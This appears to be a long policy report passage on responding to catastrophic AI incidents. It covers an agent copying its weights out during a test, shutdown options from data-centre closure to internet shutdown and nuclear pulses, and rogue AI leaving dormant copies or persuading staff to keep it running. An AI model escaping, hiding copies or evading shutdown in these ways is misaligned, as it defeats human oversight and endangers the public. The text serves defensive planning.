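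In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when they counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. Mobilising institutions quickly helps in almost every scenario, but it rarely ends the crisis by itself. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative.

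### What countries have written and what they have practised

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The paper takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also issued a technical guide to handling security incidents in generative AI services. Such a guide may help a chatbot company after a data leak, but it is less suited to an AI agent that escapes during an internal test.

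The United States has a national cyber response plan from 2016. The government published a draft update for comment in December 2024 but has not finalized it. The existing plan divides the work sensibly between agencies that help victims, pursue attackers and gather intelligence, but it was not written for an attacker that is itself software and may have no human behind it. CNAS argues that Washington still needs to prepare, even though it prefers innovation to regulation.

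Britain's rules for listing national risks make it hard to include AI emergencies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the list leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000. It treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible sudden emergency. They compare this with pandemic planning. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Britain now also tests its ability to respond to emergencies, whatever their cause, and in 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities.

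In the EU, the Commission can restrict or recall a model, while member states run most emergency services. A 2025 recommendation sets out how the two should work together in a major cyber crisis. A model's escape could therefore involve the Commission's AI staff, national cyber agencies and national governments at once.

| Place | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI security incidents in the national plan; a technical guide for AI services | Little public evidence of national exercises for an escaped AI |
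| United States | The 2016 cyber plan and a draft update | Government exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024; officials took part in RAND's exercises |
| United Kingdom | A risk assessment that largely excludes sudden AI emergencies | A test of all 23 response capabilities in 2026, not specific to AI |
| European Union | Powers over AI models; a cyber crisis recommendation | Exercises with officials in three member states, about criminal misuse and not escape |

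Other countries have started to practise too. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a full-day exercise that CIGI ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. But few countries have rehearsed with one another. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It finds relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks in 16 of them, for emergency response in around 40%, and for sharing warnings and exercising across borders in only seven.

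The figure for emergency response probably overstates how much countries have practised. To be counted, a country needs a plan that covers AI, some arrangements for coordination, review or recovery, and either an exercise or experience of a real incident. A country that once dealt with a minor AI failure could be counted without holding an exercise. But public information misses secret drills, which would make some countries look less prepared than they are.

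### A timetable for the first week

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitoring tool at an American developer reports that an agent under test is sending a large file to rented servers abroad. The file is part of the model's weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a 10-terabyte model takes about two hours and 13 minutes to copy, so each half-hour of delay allows nearly another quarter of the model to be copied.

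The timetable below is one way to divide the work. In several rows, the person named does not clearly have the necessary authority today.

| When | Decision | Who decides | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Cut the test system's outside connections | The developer's on-call security lead, without asking permission | The lead assumes that it is part of the test |
| By 1 hour | Tell the government | The same person, through a 24-hour number | Company lawyers want to establish the facts first |
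| 1–3 hours | Freeze the rented servers and preserve their contents | The cloud company, at the government's request | It waits for a court order, or deletes the evidence |
| 3–6 hours | Grade the incident and declare a provisional emergency | The duty official named in the plan | Agencies argue about whether it is a crime, a foreign attack or a loss of control |
| 6–12 hours | Ask the country hosting the servers for help | The duty official, with technical experts speaking directly | The other government suspects a cover story for an American cyberattack |
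| 12–24 hours | Advise exposed organisations and inform the public | One spokesperson chosen in advance | Forged announcements appear first |
| Days 2–3 | Decide whether to restrict computing or networks more widely | The President, advised by national security officials | Leaders overreact for fear of another attack, or wait for certainty that never comes |
| Days 3–7 | Decide whether to lift the restrictions | The government, advised by technical staff independent of the developer | Pressure to reopen businesses wins before the search is finished |
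| Day 7 | Decide whether the developer may resume testing | A regulator, if one has the power | The developer has repaired its software but not the model's habits |

The early decisions have to come before most of the meetings. If lawyers, an agency, a minister and the cloud company each took three hours, one after another, the servers would keep running for 12 hours, about as long as OpenAI's agents needed to get deep into Hugging Face's system. The developer and the cloud company should therefore have standing permission to act first and explain afterwards. A mistake at that stage would mean a paused test or an angry customer, but mistakes later in the week could kill people, so elected leaders should make those later decisions.

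Governments can rehearse the first three rows cheaply. They can ring the 24-hour numbers at 2 a.m. without warning, ask a cloud company to freeze a dummy account, and time each response. Ministers need to take part in rehearsing the later rows, because having a deputy play the minister reveals little about what the minister would authorise.

Lifting the restrictions may be the hardest decision. Gruetzemacher points out that relaxing containment before anyone has neutralised the threat would bring back the original danger. An adversarial AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, with a program that restarts them when the news suggests the danger has passed.

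A simple calculation shows how much a clean search is worth. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that a hidden copy exists, and that their search would find one 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

A second, independent search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a copy remains to under 2%. But if the AI prepared for the search and investigators would find a copy only 20% of the time, the first clean search lowers the chance only from 30% to 26%. Repeating the same search would add little, because a copy that escaped it once would probably escape it again. Officials could then lift restrictions region by region, keep watching for traffic between suspected copies, and leave the emergency team in place to restore the restrictions quickly.

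## Shutting down computing and networks as a last resort

Under the first-week timetable, the President must decide by the third day whether to restrict computing or networks more widely. Such an order is useful only if people have already built and tested a way to carry it out. In RAND's robot exercises, Smith and colleagues found that officials wanted to disconnect dangerous machines but doubted they could do so on a large scale.

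*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. They therefore need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach that person, and how to check that the switch worked. The speeds below are rough estimates, counted from when someone gives the order.

| Measure | What it would stop | How fast | What it would damage | What must exist first |
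|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one model | Copies that the developer runs | Seconds to minutes | Work that depends on the model | Tested controls and a replacement model |
| Close a data centre | Everything running in it | Minutes to hours | Other customers' services | Control over backup generators; somewhere to move essential services |
| Disable chips remotely | AI on chips with the right feature | Minutes, if the chips receive the order | Legitimate work on the same chips | The feature, built in before sale |
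| Isolate a national network | Traffic across the border, but not copies already inside | Hours or longer | Trade, payments and foreign cloud services | Agreements with network operators |
| Shut down the internet | Much of the AI's copying and coordination | About a day for the address system; longer for cables | Finance, public safety, traffic control, industry | International agreement; other ways to communicate |
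| Set off an electromagnetic pulse | Some unshielded electronics, and perhaps the power supply | Instant for each blast | Power and communications; it could start a nuclear war | Enough suitable weapons; warning to other nuclear powers |
| Release another AI | Copies on machines that it can enter | Unknown | The computers it spreads to | A tested AI with reserved computing power |

### Stopping one model

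A developer can refuse new requests, block suspicious users, give a model less computing power, or turn off one ability such as running code. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would be faster than waiting for a person to respond, but the model must not be able to access the program that triggers it.

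The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain such controls. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use them, starting with milder steps if the danger allowed. The developer would carry out the order, and the government would not get a switch of its own. The office of Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, says that ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

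According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover only companies that offer an AI system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It might therefore not cover an unreleased model, even though several of the 2026 escapes happened during internal tests. The bill also can't recall an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

In June 2026, the US government had two of the most capable American models taken offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Businesses can reduce the harm from such an interruption by keeping a second model ready, as Ofonagoro suggests in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. But taking a model away from customers does not necessarily stop it from running inside the company, where it might be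 most dangerous.

### Closing data centres and disabling chips

If the developer can't or won't stop the model, officials can close the data centres it runs in. Cutting the grid supply isn't enough, because these have backup generators. Operators would have to shut those down too, and would need to practise doing so. A powerful model may run across many machines, so officials would have to close all the relevant sites at nearly the same time, or the first closures would warn the copies still running.

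A data center that runs the AI may also hold hospital records or software that a power company needs. Operators would have to know which servers support essential services and be able to move those services elsewhere without also moving the AI.

Chips that could verify their location and switch off on a lawful order would allow a more precise shutdown. However, chips already in use without this feature would keep working, and anyone who stole the authorising key might be able to disable a whole country's AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once a dangerous system exists, governments need to focus on the running of AI systems, and measures aimed only at training become less relevant. For example, a chip that only blocked large training runs would not stop a finished model from running.

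### Cutting off the internet

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines the most drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that an AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

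One way to shut down the internet is through the border gateway protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. If all the biggest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of most of these companies at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad. Forcing only the American companies to withdraw their announcements might isolate the United States' network from the rest of the world. Monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a large change, and a clever AI could find routes through smaller networks.

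The domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as a hospital's web address into numerical addresses, looks easier to shut down. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers and their copies were shut down, DNS records stored elsewhere would keep the system working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. By then an AI could have saved the numerical addresses it needed. People rely on the names far more than software does, so shutting down DNS could do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

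Physically cutting connections would be harder to get around but also harder to do. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points (buildings where networks connect to one another) and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic, and disconnecting networks completely would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

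He concludes that the BGP and DNS attacks might be feasible, at least temporarily, but that more thorough physical disconnection is probably impossible unless countries redesign the internet to allow it. None of these methods would delete the AI, so people would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet.

### Using a nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Near its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse's strength by a factor of ten, so data centres may be among the better-shielded targets.

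The pulse is also strong over only a small area. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce more than 75% of peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses of unknown length for the atmosphere to recover. The Starfish Prime test of 1962, which the Ukrainian news site 112.ua mentions as a precedent, gives only limited guidance. The United States exploded that hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and Vermeer says that reaching peak strength on the ground generally requires an explosion below 100 kilometres.

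The United States would need enough nuclear weapons, and their electromagnetic pulses would have to damage the AI more than they damaged humanity's ability to fight it. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover sooner than a country without electricity. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe they were not under attack, although dozens of American warheads exploding above them would look like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. If officials knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut the power there.

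### Fighting AI with another AI

Vermeer discusses two kinds of AI that people might release against a rogue one. The first, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. It would have to keep changing to avoid removal. It should ideally include an off switch, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

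The second is hunter/killer AI, which would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be good enough at hacking to win while staying under human control, and Vermeer isn't sure that both are possible at once. Its main advantage would be computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to steal capacity one machine at a time.

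Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than cutting networks or using a nuclear pulse, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests releasing them first, then cutting networks to limit further spread, and keeping the nuclear pulse for last. The order makes sense because a hunter/killer AI also needs working networks to reach infected computers. Even so, he finds that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing that spread is most important. His pessimism applies to a late emergency in which America acts alone. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and says that planning with other countries beforehand could create better options.

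### Why "just shut it down" is hard

In his second Toronto lecture, Christiano argued that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. According to the introduction to the lectures, he also described the advantages AI might have over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

In a November interview that Mowshowitz quotes, he also said that developers' methods are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. He thought that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. He was discussing a delayed release, but an emergency shutdown has the same weakness, since someone else could restart a stolen model. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), an account of the lecture, adds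 that not using AI is risky while other people and countries do. A government might therefore hesitate to switch off systems that its army or economy depended on.

These difficulties are more likely to defeat a shutdown if the AI is in many places. Suppose officials have a 99.9% chance of clearing each place that holds a copy, independently of the others. If the AI is in three data centres, they have a 99.7% chance of removing every copy. If it is on 1,000 machines, the chance falls to 37%, and with 10,000 machines it is almost zero.

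When an AI is confined to a few data centres, the main obstacles to shutting it down are human. Someone has to notice the danger, managers have to accept the loss, and the AI must not have persuaded the staff to keep it running or taken over the building's controls. People can prepare for much of this by giving operators manual switches and the authority to use them.

Once an AI has spread, a shutdown may fail even if everyone is willing to carry it out. But the copies wouldn't all be equally dangerous. The 10-terabyte model in the earlier example wouldn't fit in the memory of an ordinary office computer. It would need a group of powerful chips working together, or many weaker machines with fast connections. Closing large data centres and slowing networks could therefore reduce the AI's ability to plan or attack, even if some stored copies survived. This is a good reason to keep a partial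 shutdown available, though it would only gain time to find the remaining copies.

### Wasinger and Yang's emergency brake

In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, published in *The Hill*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) want Washington to build a system in advance for AI incidents that could cause human extinction. They would otherwise leave developers mostly free to build AI. Rob Wasinger worked on Trump's 2016 transition team, and Jianli Yang is a former Tiananmen student leader whom China imprisoned.

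For early warning, companies would have to report incidents, and the government would employ its own experts to assess them. Whistleblowers would get protection and rewards scaled to the severity of the danger they exposed. If an extreme threat arose at home, officials could shut down data centres, including their on-site generators, and disable advanced chips. They could isolate dangerous operations abroad behind an "international emergency firewall". Wasinger and Yang accept that no national firewall would be enough alone, so they also want joint procedures with allies and a crisis channel with Beijing.

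They would permit a domestic shutdown only if an imminent threat to human existence had been independently verified and there was no safer alternative. The order would have to be narrow and protect essential services. Congress would define the triggers beforehand, an independent authority would approve each order quickly, and courts and Congress would then have to review it. The powers would expire automatically. Congress would have to ban using the firewall for censorship.

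These safeguards are serious, but they slow the response to uncertain evidence. By the time an independent body could verify a threat to human existence, the AI might no longer be confined to a few data centres. A workable law could keep this high standard for national shutdowns and leave brief, local ones to the standing permission described earlier.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government would be very unlikely to use a kill switch in time, and far more likely to misuse it or cause new problems. Companies might also treat the legal minimum as proof that their systems were safe. Some of the bill's triggers do invite abuse. An AI "pursuing a goal its developer never intended" could mean an attempted takeover or an ordinary programming error, and a president could use such an error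 as a pretext to close a company he disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

A hostile state that can't disable American networks itself might fake signs of a rogue AI to trick even honest officials into shutting them down. Independent checks like those described earlier would help prevent this. If the evidence proved false, ending the shutdown quickly would also limit the harm, provided that hospitals and power companies had kept working.

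### When a shutdown is worth ordering

A simple comparison shows how sure officials would have to be. Let p be the chance of an AI takeover if nobody orders a shutdown, and e the chance that a shutdown would prevent it. Let L be the number of people a takeover would kill, and C the number the shutdown itself would kill. A shutdown saves more lives than it costs if:

p × e × L > C, which means p > C ÷ (e × L)

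Suppose an AI takeover would kill a billion people (a figure invented for illustration), and the AI spreads further the longer officials wait to shut down computing and networks.

| Time since the AI escaped | Measure that might still work | Deaths it causes | Chance that it works | Worth ordering if the chance of takeover is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Close three data centres | 100 | 90% | 1 in 9 million |
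| 12 hours | Close every large data centre in the country | 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 days | Shut down the internet | 2 million | 20% | 1 in 100 |

A three-day delay raises the required probability 90,000-fold, because the measures that might still work by then do more harm and are less likely to succeed.

In the earlier detection example, a single alarm had a 0.9% chance of being a real loss of control. If one real case in a hundred would lead to a takeover, the chance of takeover after one alarm is about 1 in 11,000. That justifies closing the three data centres but not all large ones. If two independent checks agree, the chance rises to about 1 in 210, which is enough to justify closing all large data centres but not the internet.

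The first threshold is so low that officials would close the three data centres after each of the 100 false alarms a year, needlessly killing 10,000 people. As in the detection example, officials should pause the model first.

Sometimes it's better to check whether the threat is real before shutting down the internet. Suppose the AI has already spread and the chance of takeover is 2%. Doing nothing leads to 20 million expected deaths, and shutting down the internet immediately leads to 18 million. A six-hour check would confirm 95% of real threats and wrongly confirm 1% of false ones. If the delay reduces the chance that the shutdown works from 20% to 15%, waiting for the check lowers expected deaths to 17.2 million. If the delay reduces it to 10%, expected deaths are 18.2 million, so acting immediately is slightly better.

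Whether a shutdown is justified depends heavily on its effectiveness, e, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If shutting down the internet had only a 1% chance of working, officials would need to put the chance of takeover above 20% to justify it. If it would hinder people more than the AI, no probability of takeover could justify it.

A nuclear pulse that killed 500 million people and had a 10% chance of stopping an AI takeover would not be worth using even if the takeover were certain to happen and would kill a billion people. If the takeover would kill all eight billion people, the pulse would be worth using only if the probability of a takeover were above 63%. Any risk of nuclear retaliation would raise that threshold.

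## Protecting infrastructure, health and organisations

An internet shutdown would do less harm if hospitals, water companies and power stations could work offline. If working offline halved the two million deaths in the earlier example, officials could justify ordering a shutdown at a 1 in 200 chance of takeover instead of 1 in 100. The same preparations would also save lives if criminals or escaped agents caused the outage.

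### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace harm from AI through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators mostly work on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse requests or keeping their weights private. Adaptation takes the available AI as given and works on the other three. In the case of a criminal who uses AI to write a convincing email to one particular employee, a company could adapt in three ways:

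- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the state can threaten punishment.
- Defence makes the initial harm less likely. Software can warn the employee about the email, and the company can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. False documents on the company's servers would make it harder for the thief to use the real ones.

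Bernardi and colleagues think controls on development and release will become less effective as AI gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls can also block good uses. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a scientist working on a vaccine.

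Adaptation can also be too slow. Britain took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people understood them. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be irreversible.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to concentrate on technology that helps defenders more than attackers and doesn't give a central authority more power. The title stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. An air filter qualifies because it protects people in a room and is useless as a weapon. A system that watched everyone for signs of terrorism might also protect people, but whoever ran it could use it to dominate them.

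In AI 2027, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the best AI could cover the fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best could put sensors and filters in buildings. He doesn't expect people to win easily, but an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

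His argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people to stop defending themselves.

In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo doubts that these conditions would hold. He argues that if every superintelligence is misaligned, nobody else can build the advanced defences, and the AIs could fund impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. He fears that even a friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson replies that both a takeover and a large building programme would take years, so six months might not matter. He suggests that staff ask the AI for its 50 best defensive projects, ask human experts for theirs, and treat a good idea missing from the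 AI's list as a reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo thinks that staff who trusted their AI would probably never agree on what the omission meant.

After this exchange, Buterin's case is strong against criminals but weak against an AI that society already relies on. Buterin finds short timelines the most convincing objection, since people may not have time to build the defences. If liability laws weren't enough, he would want industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. That could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, but it would need much of the coordination that planners can't count on.

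Another of his ideas, which needs no treaty, is to make owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment. But a hospital can't patch a scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, so a fair law would put part of the liability on manufacturers.

### When an attacker needs only one weak point

An attacker needs only one weak point, so defenders have to protect them all. If a hospital has 2,000 connected devices and each has a 99.9% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them resist is only 14%. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with AI. He prefers protecting potential victims where possible, but notes that police hunt murderers because nobody can give everyone body armour.

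The odds can shift in the defender's favour once the attacker is inside, because a serious attack usually takes many steps and the defender needs to catch only one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, an attacker would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time. Detection helps only if someone acts on the alert, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. An attacker can also try many organisations. At the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 1,000 long attempts with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000.

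An engineered pathogen has to pass from person to person, so defenders can miss many infections and still end the epidemic if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average.

### How long defenders have before a capability spreads

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor users and block some requests. People can avoid those controls once an open-weight model has the same ability. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

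*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap between closed and open-weight models is nearly eight months, almost twice as long as public tests indicate. For hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in the middle of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026. With the same delay, open-weight models would have matched those two between August and November, so defenders may already have used up that time. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open-weight models would match them.

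Four months leaves little time to fix a serious flaw. Suppose that on 1 January a new closed model becomes able to find one in the software of a common infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. If the lag between closed and downloadable models matches Epoch's average, a model that anyone can download will be able to find the flaw 120 days later, on 1 May. The pump's manufacturer needs ten days to find the flaw with the closed model and 30 days to write and test a patch. Hospitals then take 58 days, which Security Magazine reports is the median time healthcare organisations need to resolve serious findings from security tests.

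| Step | Manufacturer gets the model at once | Manufacturer gets it after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | Day 10 | Day 70 |
| Releases the patch | Day 40 | Day 100 |
| Typical hospital installs it | Day 98 | Day 158 |
| Compared with day 120 | 22 days to spare | 38 days late |

Early access determines the result here, but even the first column is optimistic. Healthcare organisations resolved only 57.4% of their serious findings, and Security Magazine reports a half-life of 244 days, the time it takes to resolve half of them. If fixes come at a steady proportional rate, 71% of the flaws would still be open after 120 days and 55% after seven months. In transport, where the half-life is 43 days, only 14% would still be open after 120 days. A hospital would therefore gain more from patching as fast as a transport company than from three extra months of warning.

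A utility may be able to update a turbine's controls only during its annual shutdown, which has a one in three chance of falling within the four months.

Releasing a patch also starts a second, shorter interval, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Healthcare's 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in 2025 the median time between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance on a US government list of exploited flaws was five days. That figure covers only flaws that reached the list, but hospitals can't know in advance which ones will. Meanwhile, the median time to patch a listed flaw fully has risen from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's report on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations.

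### Keeping power, water and networks running

Governments can give defenders more time by giving the people who maintain important software the best models first. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that advanced AI hacking would be broadly available within the year, even though companies were trying to restrict it. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement quoted by CyberScoop. Early access should therefore go to companies that make pumps, controllers and widely shared code, as well as to banks and the army. These defenders may also need versions with fewer safeguards, because safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face found in July.

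Automated patching could shorten the later steps. An AI would find the flaw, write a fix, test it on a copy of the system and install it on a few machines before the rest. Buterin expects that software companies will eventually find nearly all important flaws this way before release. Until then, a bad automatic fix could do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. A hospital should let software patch office computers automatically but have an engineer approve changes to ventilators.

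When patches come too late, utilities need people who can run equipment by hand. After hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by travelling to substations and closing the switches. To staff 60 pumping stations with two people each over three shifts a day, a water company would need 360 trained people. Most companies could cover only their most important sites, so they should choose those sites now and keep the manual controls when they modernise. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, published guidance in October on protecting industrial control systems. NSA's *News & Highlights* describes it as a move away from relying on a secure perimeter, which means equipment inside the network would have to check who is sending it commands.

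### The December warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to replace vulnerable cryptography faster. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer probably could. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard for both.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer notice for a wider audience. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption from the latest AI models. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes the notice at greater length. The administration promised to bring AI developers, cloud companies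 and chipmakers together with infrastructure operators to harden their systems. In a separate statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance and urged organisations to speed up the change "as soon as possible".

Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography. Two of the main post-quantum standards rely on lattices, so the government was urging people to adopt methods in which Anthropic had just become slightly less confident. Outside experts still recommend the change, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the official standards.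 Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego pointed out that breaking older methods such as RSA takes far fewer quantum resources. Another expert suggested combining several methods, so that an attacker would have to break them all.

The NSA mentioned discoveries by several AI companies but didn't describe them, so it is unclear what worried it most. The investor Nic Carter wondered whether a laboratory had found a faster way to break older encryption with ordinary computers, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* blamed a rumour that AI had cracked RSA. Neither offered evidence, and officials have not said that anyone has broken current encryption.

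The deadlines are slow compared with the pace of AI development. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030, and Britain wants large organisations to finish by 2035. Waiting is risky even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because spies can store messages now and read them later. A medical record that must stay private for 30 years is safe only if today's encryption holds until 2056.

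For most organisations, being able to replace a cryptographic algorithm matters more than choosing the perfect one. The NSA warned that equipment makers may find it hard to change the signatures that protect a device's basic software once the device is sold. A hospital buying a scanner that it plans to use for 15 years should therefore ask the manufacturer how it would replace the cryptography if a new discovery made it unsafe.

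### Slowing an engineered disease

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing them with the genes of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. If 80% of companies do this, a determined terrorist will look for one of the other 20%, split an order between several companies, or buy a machine that makes DNA. A legal duty to screen that covered both sellers and machines would close more gaps than better screening by companies that already do it, although sellers abroad might still be outside the law.

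How urgently countries need this depends partly on whether AI helps amateurs in the laboratory. In the main randomised trial, reported in 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Some had AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the trial can't rule out either a large benefit or a small handicap.

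The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, which are old in this field, so it gives little idea of how much a newer model would help a trained biologist. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The two results can both be right, because answering questions about an experiment is different from helping someone with poor lab skills carry it out.

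If someone does release a pathogen, detecting it early helps because epidemics grow exponentially. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or air samples and look for unfamiliar sequences, including ones an ordinary test would miss. If cases double every five days, finding the outbreak 15 days sooner means facing an eighth as many cases.

Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people quickly by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. These are his own rough guesses. Together they give a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to about 0.8, and the disease would die out, but a 10-fold cut would reduce it only to 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading.

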